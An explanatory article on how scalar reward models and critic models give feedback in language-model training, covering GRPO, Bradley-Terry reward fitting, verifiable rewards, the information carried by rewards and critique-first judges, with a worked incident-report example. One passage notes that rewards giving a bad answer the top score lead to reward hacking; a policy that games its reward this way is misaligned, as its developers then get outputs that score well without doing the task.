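# Critic models and scalar reward models in language model training

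## What do scalar reward models and critic models produce?

Scalar reward models and critic models both judge the answers that another language model writes during its training. A scalar reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. A critic model reads the same two texts and writes an assessment, which can include where the answer goes wrong, why, and how to fix it. Developers use this feedback after pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining makes a model fluent but does little to make its answers useful to the person asking.

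Much training on feedback uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a number for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts with high numbers. A scalar reward model produces this number directly, but a developer who wants to train on critiques has to convert them into numbers or find another way to use them in training.

### How a reward changes a policy

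Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The policy is therefore a probability distribution over answers. An answer drawn during training is a *rollout*. Each rollout receives a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward.

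The adjustment follows a *policy gradient*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from human feedback, boils the whole family of methods down to one line. In the notation of language models it reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

θ stands for the weights, π for the policy, x for the prompt, and y_t for the token at position t, which follows the earlier tokens y_{<t}. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely. The factor in front of it, A_t, is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the rollout or token did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude gives a larger step. A judge's assessment of the answer affects the update only through A_t.

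The baseline reduces noise in the updates. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and every rollout gets at least 6, an update on the raw rewards would push up the probability of every rollout, even the worst. Such updates would point in the right direction only when averaged over many samples. Subtracting a typical reward doesn't change the average direction, but it makes each update far more informative.

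Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced along with a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, takes its baseline from the policy's own attempts. It draws several rollouts for the same prompt, scores them all, and uses their average reward. For rollout i in a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage in its plainest form is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

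Every token in the rollout gets this same value. If a rollout of 300 tokens has an advantage of +0.5, the update multiplies all 300 gradient terms by +0.5, regardless of how much each token contributed to the result. *DeepSeekMath* trained its mathematics model on 64 rollouts per question, scored by a learned reward model. The model's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains school word problems.

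The original recipe also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that this gives extra weight to questions the policy gets almost always right or almost always wrong. For example, if one rollout in 64 is right, the standard deviation is about 0.12, so the division multiplies every advantage by about eight. If 32 are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the multiplier is two. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division and keeps the plain subtraction above. The division changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs, so the plain form is enough for following how feedback reaches the policy.

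In either version, when a judge gives all the rollouts in a group the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if each verdict is accurate. DAPO, another popular variant, discards such groups, as Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

### Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

A scalar reward model learns its scores from people, although people rarely give it any scores to copy. Usually they read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to numbers. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the chance of a judge preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the gap between the scores:

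$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of one point gives 0.73, and a gap of three points gives 0.95.

Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes how developers build a reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single score. They then train it to minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the collected comparisons. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. People can also rank more than two answers at a time. The labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following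 instructions, ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 2.4 means nothing in isolation. Such a constant would affect a method that used raw scores, but GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this advantage, which compares answers within a group, fits well with a reward model trained on comparisons.

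A scalar reward model outputs a number with no reason attached. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, object that such a score is hard to interpret. Their own reward model, like several others, writes a critique before it scores. The standard training loss also leaves out the human judges' reasons for their choices. A judge who rejects a summary for a wrong date contributes the same kind of data point as one who rejects it for clumsy prose.

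### Rewards from a checker

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, so training doesn't need a reward model. The standard example is code, which can be checked with unit tests. A unit test is a small program that runs a function on an input and compares the output with the known correct one. If the policy's function passes all the tests, the rollout gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave this method its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is a fixed amount if a deterministic function confirms the answer and zero otherwise. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, contrasts this method with preference tuning, which trains against a learned judge instead of a program.

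*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where such checks exist: mathematics, code, formal proofs, factual questions with a database entry, and games with a winner. These checks can accept a wrong answer, such as incorrect code that passes weak tests. They can also reject a correct one, as when an exact-match check with "1/2" in its answer key rejects "0.5". The *Guide* claims that only the first kind of error remains possible, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats both as equally real.

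Rule-based checkers have one clear advantage over learned judges. A reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble its training data, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues note that a rule-based checker does not have this limitation, and they train without the penalty.

Most tasks outside that list have no program that can determine whether an answer is correct. A summary of an incident report can omit the cause, get a date wrong or blame the wrong team, and no unit test will catch all of these errors.

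### What a critic model writes

OpenAI researchers also tried out an early critic model on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write a criticism of an answer to a given question. In one example, the source text is a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does all the work himself. The last line reveals that he is a character in the video game Minecraft, but the answer under review places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique reads "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game", and a revised answer then puts the kingdom inside Minecraft.

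Saunders and colleagues separated four tasks that people often conflate: deciding whether an answer contains any flaw, writing a critique of the answer, deciding whether the critique is valid and helpful, and rewriting the answer in light of the critique. The first task produces a yes-or-no verdict, which could serve directly as a reward. The critique contains information that the verdict lacks and that people could use. Labelers who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than labelers working alone.

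*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. The model takes a question and an answer and writes a critique, typically about four comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. One task asks for a Python function that opens files only inside a certain directory. The answer checks whether the file's path begins with the directory's name. CriticGPT quotes that line, comments that a user could get around the check with a similarly named directory, and recommends a more robust function. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred the model's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. Some of a critique's claims about an answer may be false, because CriticGPT also reports bugs that don't exist.

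A *structured critique* has a fixed set of fields for each error, which makes it easier for software to count and sort than loose prose. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses five fields: the flaw's location, a description of it, a suggested revision, the type of criterion it violates, and its severity. *TIGERScore* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents an evaluation model of the same name that reports each error's location, an aspect such as accuracy or coherence, an explanation that includes the suggested revision, and a penalty between −0.5 and −5 instead of a severity word. Human reviewers judged 70.8% of its explanations accurate.

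The type and severity fields hold labels from a short list, which a program can count. The location field marks part of the answer, so in principle it could be used to direct feedback to particular tokens. The explanation and repair fields hold free text, which a person or another language model can read but a simple formula can make little use of.

### The other "critic"

Papers on training language models use "critic" both for a model that writes critiques and in a much older sense from reinforcement learning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that GRPO "foregoes the critic model", and *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) likewise says that it eliminates the "critic network". A reader who knows the term from CriticGPT could easily mistake these for claims that GRPO has no use for written critiques.

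Both passages are about a *value model*, a network that estimates at each token how much reward is still to come, given the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. For example, an output of 0.6 halfway through a summary means that the policy should receive an average reward of about 0.6 from that point on. The value model outputs only numbers, so it doesn't describe errors in the answer. It provides a baseline for calculating the advantage, and it has to be trained alongside the policy because the expected reward shifts as the policy changes.

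Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on, relies on a value model. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for removing it. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The reward also usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it difficult to learn accurate value estimates for the earlier tokens. GRPO replaces the value model with the group's average reward.

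From here on, "critic" means a model that writes an assessment, and "value model" means the network that predicts future reward. A developer can run GRPO with a critic model and no value model.

### Four summaries of one incident report

An invented example shows what each kind of feedback contains. On 17 March, a packaging plant files a short incident report. According to the report, a worn pump seal leaked coolant on 14 March and stopped Line 2 for six hours. Nobody was hurt, and the maintenance team replaced the seal. A policy being trained with GRPO has to summarize the report, and it generates four rollouts.

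| Rollout | Summary | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | A coolant leak on 14 March stopped Line 2 for six hours. Nobody was hurt. The maintenance team replaced a worn seal. | None |
| B | A coolant leak on 14 March stopped Line 2 for seven hours. Nobody was hurt. The maintenance team replaced a worn seal. | One minor (duration) |
| C | A coolant leak on 17 March stopped Line 2 for six hours. Nobody was hurt. The maintenance team replaced a worn seal. | One major (date) |
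| D | A coolant leak on 17 March stopped Line 2 for seven hours. Nobody was hurt. The cleaning team replaced a worn seal. | One major (date), two minor (duration, team) |

An error counts as major if it would mislead someone who acts on the summary. The wrong date is a major error because an investigator who pulls the machine logs for 17 March will find an ordinary day. Getting the length of the stoppage wrong by an hour is not, since the investigator would still pull the right logs. Another plant might use a different standard.

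A critic model that works correctly returns an empty list for A, one record for B and three for D. For C it returns this single record:

| Field | Entry for summary C |
|---|---|
| Location | First sentence, "17 March" |
| Type | Factual accuracy: wrong date |
| Severity | Major |
| Explanation | The report dates the leak to 14 March. 17 March is the day on which the plant filed the report. |
| Repair | Replace "17 March" with "14 March". |

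Suppose the developer turns these records into a pass/fail reward, with 0 for any summary that contains a major error and 1 for the rest. This is one of the simplest scoring functions, which are fixed code that computes a reward from critique labels. The rewards for A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.5, would double all four advantages but leave A tied with B and C tied with D.

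With these numbers, A no longer ranks above B, and C no longer ranks above D, although D repeats C's mistake and makes two more. A and B get the same advantage, so the policy isn't trained to prefer six hours to seven. A judge that gives finer-grained scores could restore the order. If a scalar reward model scored the four summaries at 2.1, 1.8, 0.3 and −0.6, the average would be 0.9 and the advantages would be +1.2, +0.9, −0.6 and −1.5.

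Even those finer scores would not show where C went wrong. C differs from the flawless A only in one date, but the pass/fail reward assigns −0.5 to every token in C, so the update makes "Nobody was hurt" less likely along with "17 March". The same sentence gets +0.5 in A and B, and such misplaced penalties should partly cancel over many groups of rollouts. The critic had already located the error and written out the correct date, but none of that information reached the policy.

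## What is lost when feedback becomes one number, and why is a number needed?

The pass/fail reward kept only one fact from the critic's record for summary C, that C contains a major error. One argument against this conversion is that a single number conveys too little of what a critique contains. The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning needs a single scale for comparing answers, which a list of errors doesn't provide.

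### How much information a reward carries

Information theory measures a message in bits, by how much uncertainty it removes. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. For a pass/fail reward, the average information per rollout depends on the policy's success rate p:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The average is highest at p = 0.5, where it is one bit per rollout. If a policy succeeds in only 2% of its attempts at a hard prompt, each failure gives 0.03 bits and each success gives 5.6 bits. Because successes are so rare, the average is about 0.14 bits per rollout. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) applies the formula to groups of eight rollouts. A group with four successes gives 1 bit per rollout, one with two successes gives 0.81, and one with a single success gives 0.54.

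GRPO can't use even all of this information, because it learns from a group of rollouts only if their rewards differ. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that N pass/fail rewards are all the same as p^N + (1 − p)^N, where p is the success rate. With eight rollouts and a 2% success rate, the chance that all eight succeed is negligible, so about 85% of groups (0.98^8) contain only failures and provide no learning signal. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 27%, but each would take eight times as much compute to generate.

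A model that rarely answers correctly learns more from seeing the right answer than from a pass/fail reward. *bits per sample*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out that a correct answer to which the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits. At 2%, that is 5.6 bits, forty times as much as the pass/fail reward carries. The two are equal at 50%, and the reward carries more above that, but on a hard task a model starts with a low probability of success. Song and colleagues place critiques between rewards and demonstrations, since a critique contains more information than a reward and is easier to produce than a full demonstration.

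If rewards carry so little information, a small number of parameters should be able to store all of it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this prediction using LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In one experiment, an eight-billion-parameter model was trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards carry at most about 320,000 bits. Training the smallest possible set of additional weights, about three million parameters, worked as well as training all the model's weights. This fits the bottleneck argument, though it would also happen if the model already had most of the skill and needed only a small adjustment.

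### Why counting bits is not enough

Reinforcement learning works much better than these figures suggest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author labels speculative, observes that strong gains can appear within ten training steps. It proposes that this happens because the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task, while most of the far more numerous bits from predicting the next token concern wording that has no effect on the outcome. The post also claims that training a model on its own successful answers works less well than policy gradients, even though it gives the model a signal at every token. It still accepts that the shortage of information is real when a policy almost never succeeds, which is why developers first train on similar material until some attempts pass.

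A 200-word critique contains many bits, but most of them reflect the critic's choice of words. A critic that wrote random complaints would produce plenty of text but no information about the answer.

The data-processing inequality implies that a reward a program computes from a critique alone can't contain more information about the answer than the critique does. If the four summaries of the incident report are equally likely, the critic's records carry two bits about which summary the policy wrote, because all four records are different. The pass/fail reward carries one bit, because it only separates A and B from C and D. A better scoring function could keep both bits, but it couldn't recover an error that the critic missed. This limit doesn't apply to a scalar reward model that reads the answer itself, so such a model can notice things that a poor critic overlooks.

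A reward can carry more information than pass/fail. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 can carry up to 3.5 bits, and a developer could in principle encode an entire critique in the digits of one long number. But the policy gradient wouldn't use the critique, because it only multiplies the update by the reward or advantage. Digits that encoded "wrong date" would make the update slightly larger or smaller without directing it at the date.

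### What a number makes possible

The critic's records alone are enough to rank some answers. Summary A has no errors, so it comes first. D repeats the errors of both B and C and adds another, so it comes last. Ranking C against a fifth summary, E, also requires weights for major and minor errors. C has one major error, the wrong date. E has the right date but makes three minor errors, getting the duration, the maintenance team and the broken part wrong. If a major error deducts five points and a minor one deducts one, C scores −5 and E scores −3, so E is better. If a major error deducts only two points, C scores −2 and is better. Someone has to choose these weights because GRPO requires an order to determine which rollouts to make more likely.

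Numbers can also be averaged, unlike written critiques such as "wrong date" and "wrong team". GRPO relies on this because its baseline is an average of rewards. Averaging also helps when a judge is unreliable. If it scores the same answer three times and gives 1, 0 and 1, the mean of 0.67 is a steadier estimate than any single score. A language model could merge three conflicting critiques into one, but it would have to determine which ones were correct.

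Most importantly, a number gives training an objective. The policy should maximize its expected reward, the average over all the answers y it might write, weighted by their probabilities:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$$

To improve J, the developer needs its gradient. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This gives

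$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The developer can't sum over every possible summary, but the right-hand side is an average that a few rollouts are enough to estimate. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it equals the true gradient on average, although any single estimate may be far off. The judge can be a person, a program or another model, because the formula uses only its output r(y). A critique can't replace r(y), because you can't multiply a gradient by a sentence.

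A biased gradient estimate is sometimes more useful than an unbiased one. Song and colleagues trained a policy on answers it had written after reading a critique. The policy would have written those answers less often without the critique, so an unbiased gradient requires reweighting each one, and the weights vary wildly for long texts. Leaving the weights out biased the gradient but consistently made training more stable and the final policy better. An unbiased estimate is also unbiased only for the reward as written. If that reward sets the wrong penalty for one kind of error relative to another, the gradient will still lead toward the wrong summaries.

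### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the strongest version of the case for numbers, the *reward hypothesis*, in 2004. It holds that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) open *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* with this hypothesis and argue that language models no longer need it.

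One objection to scalar rewards is that very different critiques can end up as the same score. "The response is redundant but correct" and "The response is compact but has many typos" might both become 0.8. Some feedback, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", has no obvious score. Another concern is that rewards aren't comparable across tasks, because praise is easier to earn on simple mathematics than on hard programming. GRPO partly corrects for this by subtracting the average reward for each prompt.

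Their alternative trains the policy to write answers that match a given piece of feedback, then prompts it for answers that match praise. On five mathematics benchmarks, this method averaged 38.7%, against 38.4% for GRPO with scores from the same judge. The test used one seven-billion-parameter model, and the difference is too small to favor either method, but the result shows that training can work without a score for each rollout.

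The number comes back in their own analysis, however. Writing c⁺ for the praise, they prove that their target policy is the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)\big] - \text{(a penalty for moving away from the starting policy)}$$

The first term is an expected reward, where the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the judge would give it that praise. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write two answers, and the judge would praise the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. The target policy writes the first answer 80% of the time. It behaves as if it had been trained on rewards of log 0.8 and log 0.2, although nobody calculated them. Luo and colleagues also used the judge's scores to select the critiques that counted as praise.

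Their results are therefore compatible with the reward hypothesis, which is about what a goal is, not how a learner should find out whether it is reaching one. A developer can have a numerical goal and still give the learner feedback that includes more than numbers. The results do challenge the common practice of reducing each critique to a score before training.

### When language feedback speeds up learning

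*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) combines a numerical goal and verbal feedback in this way. In its setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and reads feedback on it. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. The agent's *regret* is the total reward it misses by not choosing the best action every time.

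The agent considers a set of hypotheses about its situation, such as "the user enjoys fantasy films from this century". The theory makes three assumptions about them:

- The agent can work out what reward each action would earn if a given hypothesis were true.
- It has a *verifier*, which measures how badly a hypothesis conflicts with the feedback so far.
- The true hypothesis conflicts with the feedback no more than any other does, on average.

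Under these assumptions, Xu and colleagues prove that an algorithm called HELiX learns from feedback alone. Its regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts, so the average loss per attempt shrinks toward zero. How fast it shrinks depends on a quantity they call the *transfer eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which feedback on the earlier ones still leaves the reward of the next one uncertain. This dimension is small when a comment on one action reveals a lot about the others.

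The main example is a solution with L steps, where each step has |S| possible versions and only one is right. This works like a combination lock. The last column of the table gives the values of the formulas for a lock with four dials of ten digits each, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty | Four-dial lock |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | \|S\|^L | 10,000 |
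| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| × L | 40 |
| The correction for the first wrong step | L | 4 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

Most of the gain comes from locating the error. Someone who knows which dial is wrong can solve the dials one at a time instead of trying every combination. If they are also told the correct setting, they don't have to search through the positions on each dial.

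Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, feedback is never harder to learn from than reward if it is *discriminative*, meaning that whenever two hypotheses imply different rewards, the feedback lets the verifier tell them apart to the same extent. A critique that includes an accurate score is discriminative, but feedback from a critic that praises everything is not, and it can be useless. Feedback can also be excellent without being discriminative, as when a critic names the best action without saying how good any action is.

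The lock example exaggerates the advantage of verbal feedback for most writing tasks, because a partly right summary is worth something and a policy doesn't start from random guesses. The theory also covers an agent that reads feedback and adjusts its next choice without updating any weights. Xu and colleagues used a language model version of HELiX to play Battleship and Minesweeper, and it generally earned more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting. Both methods received verbal feedback, so the experiments don't measure its advantage over reward.

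The third assumption is the easiest to break because critics make mistakes. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) studies a user with K hidden requirements out of H possible ones. If the feedback only reveals when a guess is wrong, the number of guesses the agent has to test grows with H. If the feedback names a requirement the agent missed with probability at least p, the number grows with K/p. With 200 possible requirements, three real ones and p = 0.5, that is roughly 6 tests instead of 200, ignoring logarithmic factors.

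The K/p result holds only if the agent never extracts a false requirement from the feedback. An agent that acts on a misread comment can rule out every good answer for the rest of the search. Li and colleagues' algorithm therefore adopts a requirement named in the feedback only after several trial answers draw no objection. On a film recommendation task with at most 20 attempts, the algorithm succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 42% for the best prompting method with the same feedback.

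### A more accurate reward can be a worse one to train on

A reward's usefulness in training depends on more than the information it carries. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for policy gradients, the most accurate reward is not necessarily the best. The paper compares the reward used in training with a ground truth reward, which measures what the developer actually wants, and sorts the differences by their effect on learning.

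Their analysis starts from how fast training raises an answer's score inside the policy, the *logit* that determines its probability. In the simplest case, where answers share no features, the rate is

$$\text{growth of the logit of } y = \pi(y) \times \big(r(y) - \text{average reward}\big)$$

An answer therefore gains probability quickly only if its reward is above average and the policy already writes it fairly often. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and every other answer has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.64. The mediocre answer's logit grows at 0.2 × 1.44 = 0.29, about 175 times as fast as the best answer's, which grows at 0.001 × 1.64 = 0.0016. The mediocre answer soon takes up nearly all of the probability. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the best answer's advantage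 is only about 0.2, and the policy still almost never writes it.

Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. Lowering the mediocre answer's reward to −1 makes the policy move straight to the best answer. The altered reward is less accurate and less informative because it no longer distinguishes mediocre answers from bad ones, but it trains the policy faster. The proof assumes a very simple policy and answers with nothing in common. When a mediocre answer resembles the best one, as two summaries of the same report usually do, learning the mediocre answer can help the policy learn the best one.

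A wrong score usually does no harm if it is below the policy's average reward, because training will make that answer less likely anyway. A wrong score also hardly matters if the policy almost never writes that answer. Errors do harm when they give a bad answer the top score, which leads to reward hacking, or when they give a common bad answer a middling score, which can stall training as described above.

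In the incident example, the tie between C and D therefore matters little, because both scored below the average and training makes both less likely. The tie between A and B is more serious because training makes both more likely. If the policy writes B more often, B's wrong duration will gain probability faster than A's correct one.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 different reward models and checked whether this accuracy predicted how much the language models improved, using another reward model as the ground truth. A version of the measure that ignores mistakes that are probably harmless usually predicted better than the standard one, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

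Developers face the same question when they decide whether to reward partly correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. One reward required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other two gave partial credit for overlapping words. The model trained with the exact-match reward scored lowest in all three repetitions, even when the test also required an exact match. Partial credit may help because it creates differences within groups of answers that would otherwise all score zero, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

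Shang and colleagues found cases where partial credit hurt training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a full point only for both. In some cases where the model already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it learned only the easier one with half points but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In other such cases, it learned both quickly with half points, and the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the model started out satisfying the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

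## Does writing a critique first make the score more accurate?

Some judges, called *generative reward models*, write a critique and then choose the score themselves, with no fixed rule connecting the two. Researchers hope that writing lets the judge work through its assessment before scoring. Given a summary of the incident report, a scalar reward model has to produce its score immediately, while a judge that writes first can check the date, the duration and the maintenance team one at a time and base its score on what it finds.

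In experiments, writing a critique first usually makes the score more accurate, but often by only a few percentage points. On some tasks, a plain scalar model is better.

### Training one model to critique and score

Critic-RM, the reward model that Yu and colleagues developed at Meta, needs no human-written critiques. It starts from ordinary human comparisons and from a 70-billion-parameter language model that supplies its own critiques. The procedure has four steps:

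1. The model writes ten critiques of each answer and gives a score from 1 to 10 with each one.
2. The developers average the scores for each answer. They keep a comparison only if the answer that the person chose has the higher average.
3. The model refines the critiques that are left. In one version it grades them and keeps the best two per answer. In the other it merges them into summaries that retain the most common points.
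4. The model trains on two tasks together, writing the refined critiques and scoring the answers.

The final score comes from an extra output layer, as in a scalar reward model, except that this layer reads the critique as well as the prompt and the answer. It learns from the same Bradley-Terry loss. The scores from 1 to 10 serve only as a filter. The total loss is

$$L = \lambda\,\ell_{\text{critique}} + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{score}}$$

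The weight λ stays at 1 during the first pass over the data, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second pass it falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, which shifts the emphasis from critiques to scoring. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because a model benefits from seeing many varied critiques, while reward models tend to overfit after one pass. A constant weight and the reverse order both gave lower accuracy.

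On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs from chat, reasoning and safety prompts, a standard reward model trained on the same comparisons as Critic-RM picked the better answer 86.4% of the time. Critic-RM reached 89.6% with summarized critiques and 90.5% with graded ones. The paper reports a gain of 3.7% to 7.3%, but the two figures use different baselines. The 3.7% is the relative improvement over the standard reward model, or 3.2 percentage points. The 7.3% comes from a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 84.1% with only a prompt to act as a judge.

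Most of the improvement over the standard model came from safety prompts, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to about 94%. Accuracy fell slightly on easy chat prompts.

Selecting the critiques seems to matter more than writing them. Yu and colleagues also retrained CLoud, an earlier model that critiques and then scores, on the same comparisons. It reached 87.6%, only about one point above the standard model. But their filter only checks whether the scores agree with human preferences, so a critique that praises the right answer for the wrong reason can pass.

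### Sampling several critiques

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes its scores as text instead of using the extra output layer. It first writes a set of principles suited to the prompt, which for the incident report might include "dates must match the report". It then critiques the answers according to those principles and ends with a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer. A program extracts the scores.

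The developers first train the judge on its own outputs, discarding those whose scores disagree with the known preference. They then train it with GRPO, as they would a policy. An output gets a reward of 1 if it scores the best answer strictly higher than every other answer, and −1 otherwise, so a tie counts as a mistake. The principles appear to help, since accuracy dropped from 69.9% to 67.5% without them.

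Because each sample can contain different principles and critiques, the developers can sample several times and add up the scores. Suppose three samples give summaries A and B scores of 9 and 9, then 9 and 8, then 10 and 9. The summaries tie in the first sample, but A has the higher total, 28 to 26.

Liu and colleagues trained a second judge, the *meta RM*, to filter out bad critiques. It is a scalar reward model that predicts whether a set of principles and critiques leads to the right verdict. The table gives average accuracy across several reward model benchmarks.

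| Judge, all with 27 billion parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one random sample | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, most likely token at every step | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, total of 8 samples | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, total of 32 samples | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 samples according to the meta RM | 72.8% |

Eight samples score 2.7 points higher than one random sample, but only 0.7 points higher than a single output generated without randomness. Going from 8 samples to 32 adds another 0.4 points, much less than the meta RM adds.

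The results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On questions with checkable answers, the scalar model was right 66.7% of the time and DeepSeek-GRM 59.8%. With 32 samples and the meta RM, DeepSeek-GRM still reached only 63.2%. On another benchmark, RMB, the scalar model scored 57.9% and DeepSeek-GRM 69.0%.

Sampling helped CLoud much less, adding 0.3 points with eight critiques. Liu and colleagues observed that its scores barely varied even when the critiques changed a lot. One possible explanation is that CLoud's output layer relies mostly on the answer rather than the critique. Critic-RM, which has the same kind of layer, gained only 0.5 to 0.9 points from 32 critiques.

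### Does a better judge train a better policy?

Accuracy on a benchmark matters only if it leads to better training. Yu and colleagues tested this indirectly, by having Critic-RM choose the best of 16 answers instead of training a policy with it. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that a policy trained on a reasoning judge's verdicts improved steadily, but this result alone doesn't show whether training with a scalar model would have worked as well.

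Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge in policy training in *RLLM*, which is also part of *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026). The policy was Qwen3-1.7B. To build a judge for it, they collected 16 of the policy's answers to each mathematics problem, and a larger model labeled each answer correct or incorrect. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B as the judge. It reasoned about an answer, output 0 or 1, and earned a reward when its output matched the label. Finally, they trained the policy on the judge's scores, using 3,000 problems whose answers a simple program can't check.

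| Source of the policy's reward | Size of judge | Policy's average on five mathematics competitions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 35.2% |
| Best scalar reward model (AceMath) | 7B | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1, prompted to judge | 8B | 35.7% |
| Qwen3, prompted to judge | 1.7B | 38.8% |
| Qwen3, prompted to judge | 32B | 41.9% |
| Qwen3, trained to judge | 32B | 43.4% |

The main comparison, 43.4% against 36.1%, is between a 32-billion-parameter judge and a scalar model less than a quarter of its size. Neither size nor writing first fully explains the gap, because the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge also beat the scalar models, while the Llama judge did no better than they did. Finer scores can't explain it, since the best judge outputs only 0 or 1. Qwen3 may be stronger at mathematics. The scalar models were existing public ones, and a fairer comparison would use a scalar version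 of Qwen3-32B trained on the same labels.

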